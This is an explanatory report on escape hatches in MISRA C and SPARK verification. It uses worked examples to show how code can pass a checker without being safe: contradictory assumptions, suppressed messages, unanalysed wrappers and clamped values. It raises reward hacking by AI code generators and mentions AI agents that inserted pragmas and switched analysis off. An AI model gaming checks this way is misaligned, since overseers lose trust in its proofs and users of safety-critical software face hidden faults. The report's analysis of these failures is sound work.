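# Escape hatches in safety coding standards and code that passes the checks without being safe

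## Safety coding standards, their checkers and their permitted exceptions

A safety coding standard is a set of rules that bans or restricts the parts of a programming language in which people most easily make dangerous mistakes. Programmers follow one when writing software whose failure could injure someone or wreck a machine. Industry standards such as ISO 26262 for cars, DO-178C for aircraft and EN 50128 for railways require or strongly recommend that developers keep to a restricted subset of this kind, and in practice developers use software tools to check that they have.

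The most widespread of these standards is MISRA C, a set of guidelines for the C language. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, it began when Ford and Land Rover noticed that each was writing its own rules for C in cars and agreed that a common publication would serve the industry better. The first edition appeared in 1998 and the current one, MISRA C:2025, in March 2025. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, trace the dangers of C to its strengths. The language omits run-time error checking for speed, and the easy access it gives programs to the hardware also makes it easy for them to corrupt their own memory.

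SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language with much stricter typing than C. SPARK's designers chose the subset so that a tool, AdaCore's GNATprove, can prove mathematically that certain errors never occur.

### The hazard, the rule and the checker

The C function below counts how often a value occurs in an array. It follows an example in AdaCore's *Enforcing Strong Typing*, a chapter of a course that compares SPARK with MISRA C.

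```c
int occurrences(const int *data, int size, int wanted)
{
    int n = 0;
    for (int k = 0; k < size; k++) {
        if (data[k] == wanted) {
            n++;
        }
    }
    return n;
}
```

When a C program passes an array to a function, the function receives only a memory address, so the caller has to pass the length separately, here as `size`. If the array has five elements and the caller passes 6, the loop's last iteration reads `data[5]`, a sixth element that does not exist. This overrun is the hazard, the run-time fault to be prevented. The C standard leaves the result of such a read undefined, as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University explains in its coding rule *ARR30-C*. The program may count a stray value, crash, or continue with no visible error.

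Safety coding standards state their rules in prose. For example, MISRA C Rule 18.1 requires pointer arithmetic, which in C includes array indexing, to stay within the array, and Rule 18.4 advises against pointer arithmetic altogether. A checker is a program that reads source code and reports where it finds violations.

Code can pass a checker and still be unsafe. AdaCore's first version of the function stepped through memory by incrementing a pointer. The indexed version is easier to read and follows every MISRA rule that a tool can always decide, so a checker limited to those rules reports nothing. Passing 6 to the function still causes the same overrun as in the first version. Code containing that call violates Rule 18.1, but the violation can't be found by examining the function alone because it depends on a value from elsewhere in the program.

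### What a checker can promise

No tool can check Rule 18.1 completely. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will read outside an array. Take any program, replace its out-of-range reads with harmless code, and insert a deliberate overrun just before each point where it can end. The altered program overruns exactly when the original terminates, so the tool could also tell whether any program terminates. No algorithm can do that, because a programmer could then write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, loops forever if the answer is that it terminates, and stops otherwise. In *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) work through this argument for division by zero and extend it to buffer overflows and other run-time errors. In the revision of MISRA C:2012 that they studied, 37 of the 158 rules are undecidable in this sense.

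For an undecidable rule, a tool therefore needs a third result besides yes and no, "don't know", and its designers must choose whether to report these cases. Reporting none of them will miss real violations, while reporting all of them will also produce false alarms about correct code. The *Draft language-specific annex for SPARK* (2011), from the international standards group on programming-language vulnerabilities (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23), gives the usual definition of soundness: a checker is sound for a class of fault if it never wrongly reports that a program is free of that fault. The annex adds that soundness always rests on assumptions, such as correct compilation and reliable memory.

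AdaCore's *Preface* to the same course goes further, claiming that MISRA checkers mostly ignore undecidable rules. AdaCore sells a competing approach, so the claim deserves some caution, but MISRA (2020) itself accepts the underlying limit, telling users that no tool will ever find every violation without raising false alarms.

### Proof obligations and contracts

GNATprove aims for soundness through proof. In the Ada assignment `A (I + J) := P / Q`, where the array `A` holds only natural numbers, the sum may overflow, the index may fall outside the array, `Q` may be zero, the quotient may overflow, and the result may be negative. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* explains that an Ada compiler inserts a run-time check for each of these errors, and a failed check raises an exception. GNATprove turns each check into a proof obligation, a logical statement that it must prove before it accepts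 the code. For the index, it must prove that `I + J` lies between the first and last index of `A` on every possible execution.

GNATprove mostly examines one subprogram (Ada's word for a function or procedure) at a time. What it needs to know about the others it takes from their contracts. A contract consists of a precondition, which the subprogram requires of its callers, and a postcondition, which it promises them. The counting function looks like this in SPARK:

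```ada
function Occurrences (Data : Int_Array; Wanted : Integer)
  return Natural
  with Post => Occurrences'Result <= Data'Length;
```

An Ada array carries its own bounds, so the caller does not pass a separate length that could be wrong. The body loops over `Data'Range`, so the obligation about the index follows at once. To prove the postcondition, GNATprove needs the programmer to supply one loop invariant, which states that at the start of each iteration the count `N` is at most `K - Data'First`, the number of elements already visited. Both are zero on the first iteration. Each iteration raises `N` by at most one and the number of visited elements by exactly one, so after the last element `N` cannot exceed the length of the array. The invariant also ensures that `N + 1` never overflows, because the indices of this array type start at 1 or higher.

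When GNATprove has proved every obligation of this sort, the code can have no run-time errors, such as overflows, out-of-range indexes or similar failures. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, part of the SPARK user's guide, calls this level Silver, the third of five, and recommends it as the default target for critical software. Reaching Silver does not rule out running out of memory or show that the program computes the right thing. A function that ignored its input and always returned 0 would also have no run-time errors, and it would satisfy the postcondition above.

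Programs with a proof at this level are often compiled without run-time checks, which typically slow a program by around 10%. AdaCore presents the proof as grounds for leaving them out. If the proof rested on something false, no run-time check will catch the error, and an out-of-range index can read or overwrite memory outside the array, as it can in C.

### Why exceptions have to exist

It would be simple to demand that all code pass all checks with no exceptions. Real control software could not meet that demand.

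Much safety-critical code has to communicate with hardware. A sensor or motor controller is often accessed through a fixed memory address, and to read it in C the programmer converts an integer into a pointer, which MISRA Rule 11.4 advises against. In their 2018 paper, Bagnara and colleagues use this case to explain that a guideline marks something dangerous, which a programmer may do only if it is necessary and safe, and a colleague can quickly see that it is both. SPARK also allows a variable at a fixed address, but GNATprove issues a warning because it cannot account for what the device will write there.

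When a SPARK program calls an operating system or a C library, GNATprove has no SPARK body to analyse, so it relies on whatever postcondition the programmer wrote for the foreign function. Somebody has to establish by testing or review that the function satisfies it. SPARK also restricts pointers through an ownership policy, under which only one pointer at a time may be used to change a piece of memory. A doubly linked list breaks this policy because neighbouring elements point at each other, so developers must either redesign the structure or hide it from the analysis.

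Checkers also raise false alarms. AdaCore estimates that GNATprove typically proves 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically, which leaves 200 to 500 for people to deal with in a program with 10,000 checks. Some will be real faults, but others will be true statements that the automatic provers cannot prove, most often because they involve division, modulo or floating-point arithmetic.

Whether code is safe can depend on facts that are not in the code. A signed 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after about 25 days. If maintenance staff restart the device every week, the overflow cannot happen, but the maintenance schedule cannot be determined by analysing the source. AdaCore gives the maximum time between resets as an example of a legitimate reason an engineer may record for accepting an unproved check.

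MISRA also concluded that developers must sometimes break its rules. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021), in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*, write that developers *have to* deviate from a guideline where compliance would harm code quality, block access to hardware or prevent the use of suitable existing code. They can never deviate from mandatory guidelines, and any violation of a "required" guideline must be recorded and approved as a deviation. MISRA does not accept the developer's convenience as a reason, and warns that without a disciplined process people will easily abuse the freedom to deviate. Even a deviation written in good faith can permit unsafe code. AdaCore points out that the sample deviation MISRA printed as a model allows a multiplication that can overflow.

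### Five routes past a check

Suppose GNATprove reports that an array index might be out of range. Apart from finding the fault and repairing it, or supplying the missing steps of a proof, a programmer has five ways to make the report go away:

1. Exclude the code: switch off analysis for that part of the program, which in SPARK means marking it `SPARK_Mode => Off`.
2. Assume the fact: state that the index is in range, for example with `pragma Assume`, and let the prover build on it.
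3. Justify the message: leave the check unproved and record why it is acceptable, as a MISRA deviation does for a broken rule.
4. Rewrite the line: change the code until the checker no longer reports it.
5. Weaken the specification: loosen or delete part of a contract so that less remains to prove.

Excluding, assuming and justifying depend on escape hatches, which are documented features of a language or tool that exempt code from a check or make the checker accept a fact without proof. Escape hatches leave a marker in the source or in a project record that a reviewer can search for. Rewriting and weakening need no special feature, and the result looks like ordinary code with an ordinary contract, so a reviewer may have to compare it with an earlier version to notice that something was removed.

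Each route has legitimate uses, and rewriting is the hardest to judge. AdaCore warns against "pleasing the tools" and tells users to justify a message rather than change a program merely to get fewer messages. MISRA, by contrast, accepts that editing the code is sometimes the quickest way to deal with a doubtful report. Bagnara and colleagues give a reason to welcome some rewrites. A sophisticated analysis might prove that a variable always receives a value before use, even when the assignments are scattered through nested loops, but a human reviewer could not confirm it in a minute, so simpler code that a simpler checker can follow serves the rule's purpose better. A good rewrite therefore makes it easier to see why the code is safe, rather than only removing the message. In AdaCore's example of a bad rewrite, a C compiler warns when a program uses the integer 42 as a pointer, and an explicit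 cast removes the warning even though the program still writes to address 42.

Weakening a specification can be just as innocent, since first drafts of contracts are often too strict. But if the contract of `Occurrences` had required the exact count and someone weakened it to "at most the length of the array", the function that always returns 0 would pass.

In this report, gaming a check means passing it without achieving what it was meant to ensure. The research literature also calls this specification gaming or reward hacking. People do game checks. In eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Andrew Banks, who chairs the MISRA C working group and comes from a company that sells checking tools, blamed many vulnerabilities on developers who take shortcuts around reliable practice. An engineer who takes such a shortcut at least risks having to defend it to a colleague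 or an auditor.

If an AI model's training rewards it whenever the checker accepts its code, a pass that rests on a false assumption gets the same reward as one that rests on a proof, unless whoever designs the reward also looks at how the model got the pass. That is a reason to expect more gaming from such a model than from people, but it does not show that more gaming happens. The question for the cases that follow is whether a code generator rewarded for passing checks uses these five routes more than human engineers do. Counting assumptions and exclusions is not enough to answer it, because some of them are necessary. It also matters whether the hazard was still in the code after the checker accepted it.

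## Assumed and justified checks: a glider's GPS code

In SPARK, a programmer can assume a fact or justify a message with a one-line pragma, an instruction to the compiler or another tool placed among a program's ordinary statements. The example below uses both pragmas on the millisecond counter described earlier, in a device that staff restart every week. `Natural'Last` is the largest value the counter can hold.

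```ada
--  Assuming the fact
pragma Assume (Ticks < Natural'Last, "restarted every week");
Ticks := Ticks + 1;

--  Justifying the message
Ticks := Ticks + 1;
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
                 "overflow check might fail", "restarted every week");
```

Engineers use both pragmas in ordinary work, and AI agents have inserted them too, as a later section describes.

### What the two pragmas do

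`pragma Assume` states a condition that GNATprove relies on in the code that follows but does not check. In a minimal example from AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas*, a procedure assumes that `X` is positive and then asserts the same thing. GNATprove reports the assertion as proved and issues no message about the assumption. In the example with the counter, GNATprove likewise uses the assumption to prove that no overflow occurs.

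`pragma Annotate` stops GNATprove from listing a check as open, even though GNATprove still cannot prove it. The second argument is either `False_Positive`, meaning that the check cannot fail, or `Intentional`, meaning that it can fail but the programmer does not consider that a bug. GNATprove treats the two alike. According to AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, the third argument is a pattern that GNATprove matches against the text of its messages, and the fourth is a justification for human reviewers. Where the programmer puts the pragma matters more than which label they choose. The pragma normally covers the statement before it, but if that statement is a loop or an `if`, it covers everything inside, including matching messages that nobody has examined.

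The two pragmas also affect GNATprove's summary table differently. The sample table in AdaCore's *How to View GNATprove Output* has 474 run-time checks, of which 458 are proved, 16 justified and none unproved. The "Justified" column counts only checks covered by `pragma Annotate`. A check that passes because of a `pragma Assume` counts as proved. A reader can therefore see from the table how many checks people have justified, but has to search the source code to find which proofs rest on assumptions. According to AdaCore's *SPARK 26 Release Notes*, GNATprove now prints a success message when every check is either proved or annotated.

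An assumption can serve as a test at run time. According to *Pragma Assume*, a page of GCC's manual, it has the same effect as an ordinary assertion but has its own switch. If the developers compile the program with assertions enabled, the program evaluates the condition whenever it reaches that line and raises an exception if the condition is false. By default the compiler leaves assertions out, so the assumption has no effect on the running program, even though GNATprove has relied on it. `pragma Annotate` adds no code in either case. The compiler's own overflow check stays in the program unless the developers have turned run-time checks off.

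### How a contradiction proves everything

Call everything GNATprove knows at some point in the program the context. It comes from types, preconditions and earlier assignments. Let P be an earlier check or assumption, and Q the fact that the next check requires. GNATprove then has to prove that

*context and P imply Q.*

P belongs on the left because an execution that fails P is supposed to stop there, so only executions that satisfy P reach Q. If a program asserts the same unproved property twice in a row, GNATprove reports that the first assertion might fail and that the second is proved. This reasoning is correct as long as the program stops at the first failure. If the developers have compiled the checks out, execution continues past the failure, and the second property can be false even though GNATprove reported it as proved.

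GNATprove assumes P when it analyses the code after the check, whether it has proved P, failed to prove it or accepted it from the programmer. Annotating an unproved check therefore only removes the message that would have alerted a reader to the assumption.

Trouble starts when P contradicts the context:

```ada
N := 10;
pragma Assume (N < 5);
Ratio := 100 / Divisor;
```

Suppose that `Divisor` can be 0. Without the second line, GNATprove reports that the division might fail. With it, GNATprove has to prove that *N = 10 and N < 5 imply Divisor ≠ 0*. Since 10 is not less than 5, the left side is never true, and an implication with a false left side holds whether or not its right side is true. The automatic prover therefore finds no values that break the implication, and GNATprove reports the division as safe. The division still fails when the program runs with `Divisor` equal to 0.

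This proof is vacuous. The assumption doesn't mention `Divisor`, and it would equally prove any other claim about the code that follows. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

A false assumption does not always contradict the code. If `N` came from a sensor instead of being set to 10, it might or might not be less than 5, and the same assumption would prove only what follows from `N < 5`, leaving the check on `Divisor` unproved. Such an assumption does limited damage to the proof, but it is harder to detect because nothing in the code conflicts with it.

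### The glider and its false alarm

Becker, Regnath and Chakraborty (2017), in *Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider*, describe an example of this from the Technical University of Munich. The team built a weather balloon that carries a light glider above 10 kilometres. At a chosen altitude the glider detaches and flies its instruments back to the launch site. Extreme cold, strong winds and unreliable GPS data at that height make the software hard to test, so the team ran GNATprove throughout development and shaped the design around what it could prove. Their first goal was to make all the SPARK code free of run-time errors, because an exception would end the task it occurred in.

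They wrote the application largely in SPARK, but most of the software beneath it lay outside. In SPARK a subprogram has a specification, which other code sees, and a body, which does the work. Becker and colleagues report these figures for the release they launched:

| Part of the software | Lines of code | Bodies in SPARK | Specifications in SPARK | Obligations | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
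| Application | 6,750 | 81.9% | 99.4% | 3,214 | 88.1% |
| Hardware layer | 32,903 | 15.5% | 23.5% | 765 | 92.5% |
| Run-time system | 15,769 | 8.6% | 11.8% | 2 | 100% |
| All | 55,422 | 30.0% | 38.5% | 3,981 | 88.8% |

Part of the hardware layer is generated definitions with no subprograms, so its low coverage somewhat exaggerates the gap. Even so, more than 400 obligations were open at launch. The proved share is below the range AdaCore gives as typical for run-time checks. The project lasted only three months, and the team considered most of the open obligations fixable. Over 70% of the unproved floating-point obligations came from one workaround. The compiler's system for checking physical units could not handle some generic and vector calculations, so the team used plain numbers without range limits.

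The GPS code contained the vacuous proof. One procedure, `Read_From_Device`, began by filling an array with zeros, and GNATprove reported that a length check on this line might fail. A length check verifies that an array has the length its type requires. The check could not fail here, so the developer marked the message as a false positive with `pragma Annotate`. Another procedure, `Poll_GPS`, used the array. Slightly simplified, it did this:

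```ada
Read_From_Device (Buf);                  --  Buf holds 92 bytes
Altitude := To_Int32 (Buf (60 .. 64));   --  To_Int32 requires 4 bytes
```

Positions 60 to 64 are five bytes, because the range includes both ends. The precondition of `To_Int32` requires an input of exactly four bytes, so this call always violates it. GNATprove reported the precondition as proved.

Becker and colleagues explain that everything after the initialisation had become virtually unreachable to the prover, so it accepted every later obligation. An ordinary false alarm doesn't have this effect, because if the provers run out of time on a true statement P, assuming P contradicts nothing. Here GNATprove's internal model of the program must have made the length check impossible to pass, so assuming that it had passed ruled out every execution beyond that line. The alarm and the fault were in different procedures,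 which contracts normally allow GNATprove to analyse separately. The paper mentions inlined subprograms as an exception, and `Read_From_Device` had no contract, so GNATprove probably analysed its body as part of `Poll_GPS`.

The developer's annotation correctly stated that the length check could not fail. A careful reviewer would have approved it, and the off-by-one error would have stayed hidden. GNATprove assumes that an unproved check has passed whether or not anyone has justified it, so the annotation did not cause the vacuous proof. But it removed the only visible sign that something was wrong nearby. The project therefore shows an escape hatch concealing a failure that was certain to occur, without anyone gaming a check. AdaCore later corrected the false alarm about the length check in GNATprove.

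The paper calls the slice a severe defect but does not link it to any accident. According to the project's code page, tum-ei-rcs' *StratoX Weather Glider*, an exception in the flight-critical task makes the software restart in the air, reload its last known values and continue the mission without repeating the pre-flight checks. This safeguard helps with a rare fault, but an exception at every GPS reading would recur after each restart.

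### A postcondition that proved an overflow safe

Contradictions can also enter through contracts. Becker and colleagues give the example of a function whose postcondition requires a result of `X + 1` for any integer `X`. Its caller sets a variable to the largest integer, adds 1, and passes the result to the function. The addition must overflow, yet GNATprove reported it as proved.

The error came from how GNATprove uses contracts. AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations* explains that the tool generally translates a function's contract into an axiom, a statement the provers take as true. Here the axiom was that the function returns `X + 1` for every integer `X`. For the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, the result would have to be 2,147,483,648, which is too large for the function's return type. The axioms contradicted each other, and the contradiction affected the whole caller,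 including the addition *before* the call.

GNATprove did warn that computing the postcondition might overflow, so an attentive developer could have fixed it. In a variation, the function's body also computes `X + 1`. The warning then appears at the body, and GNATprove reports the postcondition as proved because any execution that reaches it has already done the same addition without overflowing. A developer who looks only at the contract and the caller sees no warnings. The optional listing produced by the `--assumptions` switch shows that the caller's freedom from run-time errors depends on both the function's body and its postcondition. An unresolved message about one subprogram can therefore undermine the results for another.

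One false premise in the project came from the run-time system, not the application code. GNATprove assumes that floating-point arithmetic follows the IEEE 754 standard, which includes subnormal numbers, values too close to zero for the usual format. The glider's processor supported them, but the run-time system was wrongly configured as if it did not. As a result, a procedure that GNATprove had proved free of run-time errors occasionally raised an exception, in one case on a product of about −8.7 × 10⁻⁴¹. This tended to happen after the glider had been level and still on the ground for a while. No review of pragmas or contracts would have found the configuration error, which was fixed in a later version of the run-time system.

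### Clamping a latitude into range

The GPS receiver sends latitude as a 32-bit integer in units of one ten-millionth of a degree. Such an integer can represent values up to about 214.7 degrees, while the glider's latitude type allows only −90 to 90. GNATprove therefore cannot prove the range check on the conversion. A programmer can satisfy it by clamping the value, that is, replacing anything too large with the maximum and anything too small with the minimum:

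```ada
if Reading > 90.0 then
   Reading := 90.0;
elsif Reading < -90.0 then
   Reading := -90.0;
end if;
```

The proof is now sound. Every value that reaches the latitude variable is within range, and the code contains no assumption or annotation for a reviewer to find. But if a faulty receiver sends 214.7 degrees, the clamp passes 90 degrees, the latitude of the North Pole, to the navigation code with nothing to mark it as an error. Without the clamp, the same reading would have raised an exception.

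Becker and colleagues found that almost every clamp in their project hid a boundary case that needed proper treatment, usually because a requirement was missing. Here nobody had specified what the glider should do with faulty GPS values. GNATprove's original message showed that a reading could be impossible, and the clamp discarded that information. A better repair, in principle, would have been to treat an impossible latitude like a lost GPS fix, for which the team had specified and proved the glider's behavior.

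Clamping is sometimes correct. A control surface can only turn so far, and the requirements may specify limiting commands to that angle. A checker that looks only for out-of-range values can't distinguish that limit from the clamped latitude, because the difference is in how the rest of the system interprets the number.

### When to assume and when to leave the message open

`pragma Assume` is for facts that developers cannot establish from the program alone. GCC's documentation gives the example of code that works only if a certain integer type has at least 64 bits, which the developers must confirm from information outside the program. Assumptions can also help where the proof tool is limited. GNATprove handles square roots and trigonometric functions poorly, and AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* suggests using an assumption to supply missing information when no prover can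 prove a true check.

AdaCore generally prefers `pragma Annotate` for a simple run-time check, because an assumption made with `pragma Assume` can affect many later checks. It recommends `pragma Assume` when several proofs depend on the same outside fact. For example, an external search routine might return either 0 or the position of a matching element. One assumption next to the call, with a reference to the routine's documentation, is easier to review than a separate justification at every use of the result.

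AdaCore also advises keeping assumptions as small as possible. In its example of a counter, the stated reason is that the count always stays below 1,000, but the code assumes only that the count is below the maximum, which is all the addition requires. Small assumptions also help with maintenance. A programmer who knows that a call's precondition holds can write out its current conditions as an assumption. If a colleague later adds a condition to the precondition, the assumption won't cover the new condition, and GNATprove will report the call again.

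Becker and colleagues are more sceptical of `pragma Annotate`. They recommend leaving false alarms visible as warning signs or, better, rewriting the code so that GNATprove can prove it, for instance by splitting long expressions into several statements or giving numeric types tighter ranges. Unlike the clamp, such a rewrite gives the prover more information without changing the values.

Their advice is hard to reconcile with a common workflow, the first that AdaCore lists for teams, in which GNATprove must finish without any messages and the team therefore has to justify every check it cannot prove. A new message is easy to notice in an otherwise clean report, but would hardly stand out among more than 400 open obligations, as in the glider's launch release. However, the clean result for the glider's GPS code was wrong. Rewriting the code avoids this dilemma when it is possible. Otherwise,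 the team has to decide who reviews the justifications and how, a question covered in a later section on acceptance rules.

Justifications also go out of date. Moy's *GNATprove Tips and Tricks* describes how a change to the code or a better version of the tool can leave an annotation with nothing to justify. GNATprove warns about these annotations by default. AdaCore's *Miscellaneous warnings reported by GNATprove* lists one warning for annotations that match no message and another for those that match only proved checks. Neither would have helped with the glider, because its annotation still matched a message for an unproved check.

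### What GNATprove does about contradictions today

By default, GNATprove does not look for contradictions. According to AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove*, a contract or assumption that is always false may make the rest of the analysis unsound. The switch `--proof-warnings=on` makes GNATprove search for such cases, which takes about one second for each property. AdaCore's *Messages reported by Proof* lists warnings for preconditions, postconditions and assumptions that are always false, and for unreachable branches and unreachable code. The assumption in the example above, that `N` is less than 5 when it is 10, is an obvious candidate for such a warning. Developers can also have GNATprove treat these warnings as errors, so that a contradiction it detects stops the build.

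AdaCore compares the switch to a smoke detector for cases in which the tool has wrongly ended up with inconsistent facts, as happened with the glider. It is unclear whether the switch would have caught that fault, because AdaCore describes the search for dead code as covering branching points, and the faulty GPS code had no branch between the call and the bad slice. AdaCore also states that the absence of a warning does not guarantee consistency. No such search can detect a false assumption that contradicts nothing in the code.

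Running the program can catch both kinds of error. If the developers compile it with assertions enabled, a false assumption raises an exception on the first test that violates it. With precondition checks switched on, any test that polled the GPS would have failed at the glider's bad slice. Becker and colleagues concluded that static analysis was ready to replace unit tests but that integration tests, which run the parts of the software together, were still necessary.

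## Code the SPARK prover does not analyse

A programmer can use `pragma Assume` or `pragma Annotate` to get past particular checks, but excluding a whole function from analysis removes every check inside it. GNATprove still analyses the code that calls the function, relying on the function's contract.

### SPARK_Mode and its three values

Programmers control the analysis with `SPARK_Mode`, which they attach to a specification or body or write as a pragma. AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Aspects and Pragmas* defines three values:

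- `On` means that the code must obey SPARK's restrictions and that GNATprove analyses it.
- `Off` means that the code may use all of Ada, that GNATprove does not analyse it, and that SPARK code may not refer to it.
- `Auto` means that GNATprove does not analyse the code but works out whether SPARK code may refer to it. Programmers can write `Auto` only in configuration pragmas, which set the default for a file or project.

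A program with no `SPARK_Mode` setting is ordinary Ada, and GNATprove analyses none of it. AdaCore's *Identifying SPARK Code* recommends marking individual units `On` if only a few are in SPARK. If most of the program is in SPARK, it recommends making `On` the default and marking the exceptions `Off`.

A subprogram's specification and body can have different `SPARK_Mode` settings. A package, Ada's unit for grouping related declarations, has four parts that can differ: the public declarations, the private declarations, the declarations in the body, and the statements that run at start-up. A programmer can keep a function's specification in SPARK and mark only its body `Off`, and SPARK code can still call the function. After an explicit `Off`, no later part of the same unit can be `On`, so a function with an `Off` specification cannot have an `On` body. An `Off` region also cannot contain `On`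 code.

Under this rule, a programmer cannot exclude a long procedure and switch analysis back on for a few lines in the middle. The programmer can still keep the procedure `On` and move a few lines into a local subprogram whose body is `Off`, which AdaCore lists as a typical use.

Generics, templates that a program fills in with particular types, are an exception. If a program fills in a template inside an `Off` region, GNATprove ignores any `On` marks in that copy. A source file can therefore contain `SPARK_Mode => On` even though GNATprove has not analysed every copy of the code.

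### A sensor function that breaks its contract

The example below controls a valve according to how full a tank is. The table `Opening`, indexed from 0 to 100, gives a valve setting for each percentage. Everything is in SPARK except the body of `Level`.

```ada
--  In the package specification
function Level return Integer
  with Volatile_Function,
       Post => Level'Result in 0 .. 100;    --  taken on trust

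--  In the package body
function Level return Integer
  with SPARK_Mode => Off
is
   Register : Integer
     with Import, Volatile, Address => Sensor_Address;
begin
   return Register;                         --  not analysed
end Level;

procedure Set_Valve is
   Now : constant Integer := Level;
begin
   Valve := Opening (Now);                  --  index check proved
end Set_Valve;
```

`Volatile_Function` tells GNATprove that two calls may return different values, as they would for any sensor. For the last line of `Set_Valve`, GNATprove has to prove that

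*Level'Result is in 0 .. 100 implies Now is in 0 .. 100.*

This is trivially true because `Now` holds the result of `Level`. GNATprove reports the index check as proved and does not compare the postcondition with the line that returns the register.

Suppose the register holds the output of a 12-bit converter, which runs from 0 for an empty tank to 4,095 for a full one. When the tank is half full, the register holds about 2,048. If the developers kept Ada's run-time checks, the program then raises an exception on the line that GNATprove proved safe. If they removed the checks because of the proof, the program reads memory almost 8 kilobytes past the end of the table, assuming four bytes per entry, and sets the valve to whatever value is there. A quick test might miss this, because the register holds a number between 0 and 100 while the tank is less than about 2% full, and the program then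 runs without an error. It still treats a reading of 41, which means 1%, as 41%.

In a test with contracts enabled, the program would raise an exception as soon as `Level` returned, next to the mistake.

### What the programmer has to guarantee

AdaCore makes the programmer responsible for ensuring that an unanalysed body is consistent with its SPARK specification. The body must behave like one that could have been written in SPARK. No SPARK body could return 2,048 and satisfy the postcondition of `Level`. A violation can "invalidate any or all analysis" of the program's SPARK code, so it may affect more than the analysis of the immediate caller.

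GNATprove assumes more about an unanalysed subprogram than its postcondition, so a reviewer who checks the body only against the postcondition will miss most of the assumptions. AdaCore's full list also requires the subprogram to return values that belong to their types, set all its outputs, and access only the global variables that its contract allows. The subprogram must not raise undeclared exceptions or leave two names for the same memory where SPARK forbids it. An ordinary function must also always return.

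Unanalysed code that calls a SPARK procedure must also satisfy the procedure's precondition, which GNATprove does not check for such calls. A fully proved library can therefore fail when an ordinary Ada program passes it arguments that violate a precondition.

An impossible postcondition can also make the callers' proofs vacuous, as in the glider team's `X + 1` example. If the body were in SPARK, GNATprove would leave some check unproved, but it does not examine an `Off` body. By default, it uses a doubtful postcondition only for inputs that the program actually passes to the function. AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* warns that this safeguard is not foolproof. The safeguard also slows the provers, and developers can switch it off.

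Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, in *Explicit Assumptions*, proposed that verification tools print what each result depends on. Leaving out the conditions on how other code calls `Set_Valve`, their rule gives for the valve example:

*Effects(Level) and Contract(Level) and AoRTE(Level) imply AoRTE(Set_Valve).*

*Effects* means that the function reads and writes only the variables it is supposed to, *Contract* means that it satisfies its postcondition, and *AoRTE* means that it has no run-time errors. They call the right-hand side a claim rather than a guarantee until somebody has verified everything on the left. GNATprove's `--assumptions` switch now lists these three kinds of assumption for unanalysed subprograms that SPARK code calls, but not the assumptions about unanalysed code that calls SPARK subprograms.

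### Imported subprograms

To call a C function from SPARK, a programmer writes a specification for it and marks it `Import`. GNATprove assumes the function's contract is correct without checking it, as it does for an `Off` body. Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, it also assumes that the function reads and writes no global variables, always terminates, and accepts any arguments. If the C function crashes when it receives zero and the programmer wrote no precondition to exclude zero, GNATprove will accept SPARK code that passes it.

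GNATprove also treats a subprogram as imported if its body is missing or if the project file excludes the source file from analysis. The exclusion leaves no marker in that file, so a reviewer who searches only the Ada code for `SPARK_Mode => Off` will miss it.

Kanig and colleagues describe how a project at the company Altran UK handled this boundary. The user-interface program of a large mission-critical system, which they could not name, had 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of MISRA C. The team kept a list of what the SPARK proofs assumed about the C code and assigned a way to verify each item:

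| Assumption about the C code | How the team verified it |
|---|---|
| Parameter types match | Generated both declarations from one description |
| Variables are initialised; no side effects; no dynamic memory | MISRA checker |
| No two names for the same memory | MISRA checker and review |
| Only the declared data is read or written; no interaction between threads | Review |
| Outputs are in range; contract is satisfied | Review and tests |
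| No run-time errors | Tests |

SPARK requires a called procedure to set every output parameter. GNATprove's predecessor could not check this in C, so the review checklist required each C function to set its output parameters unconditionally. The team also collected every comment that silenced the MISRA checker and verified that none undermined the SPARK analysis.

Kanig and colleagues report that the approach was reliable, but that keeping the argument and its evidence up to date took considerable time and paperwork. The claim that the SPARK code had no run-time errors still depended on tests of the C functions it called, which are weaker evidence than a proof. But anyone challenging the claim could see which evidence to examine.

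### Moving a violation into a wrapper

Suppose a programmer reads the raw register value into `Raw` and uses it directly as an index into `Opening`. GNATprove correctly reports that the index might be out of range. The programmer can get rid of the message by moving the expression into a function of its own:

```ada
function Opening_At (Raw : Integer) return Natural;

function Opening_At (Raw : Integer) return Natural
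  with SPARK_Mode => Off
is
begin
   return Opening (Raw);
end Opening_At;
```

The original line becomes `Valve := Opening_At (Raw)`. The function has no precondition, so GNATprove assumes any integer is acceptable and has nothing to prove about the argument. The compiled program reads the same wrong element as before.

The wrapper also raises the share of checks proved. If the program had 200 checks and GNATprove proved 199, the share was 99.5%. After the change there are 199 checks and GNATprove proves them all. The summary table counts only the checks that GNATprove generated, and GNATprove generates none for an `Off` body. To notice the difference, a reader has to look beyond the table to the part of the results file where, according to AdaCore, GNATprove lists the units and subprograms it analysed. Rewarding a programmer or a model for a high proved share therefore also rewards wrappers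 like this one. A later section describes an AI agent that switched SPARK off.

The percentage of proved checks does not show how much of the program was analysed. A high percentage alongside a large unanalysed part is not by itself a sign of a trick. The glider's hardware layer had both, and code of that kind often has to stay outside SPARK.

adacovex (2026), a small open-source tool for assessing Ada programs, publishes a record of its own proofs that includes both the number of checks proved and the number of units skipped. In September 2026 GNATprove proved all 876 of its checks, and the project rated itself Platinum, the highest of AdaCore's five levels. An audit in August had counted 196 skipped "units". These appear to be mostly individual subprograms, because the audit lists 15 of them in a single file. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 56 analysed units in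 the headline result.

Most of the skipped code reads files, starts other programs or uses the network, but some only manipulates text and numbers. During the audit, the developers brought nine such functions into SPARK, and GNATprove proved all 233 checks this added. The record lists 13 more that stayed outside because their proofs failed or ran out of time. In one, eight overflow and index checks remained unproved even with three times the usual proof budget. In another, which converts digits into a number, GNATprove could not prove that multiplying by ten never overflows. The developers write that including these functions would have broken the project's requirement of zero unproved checks.

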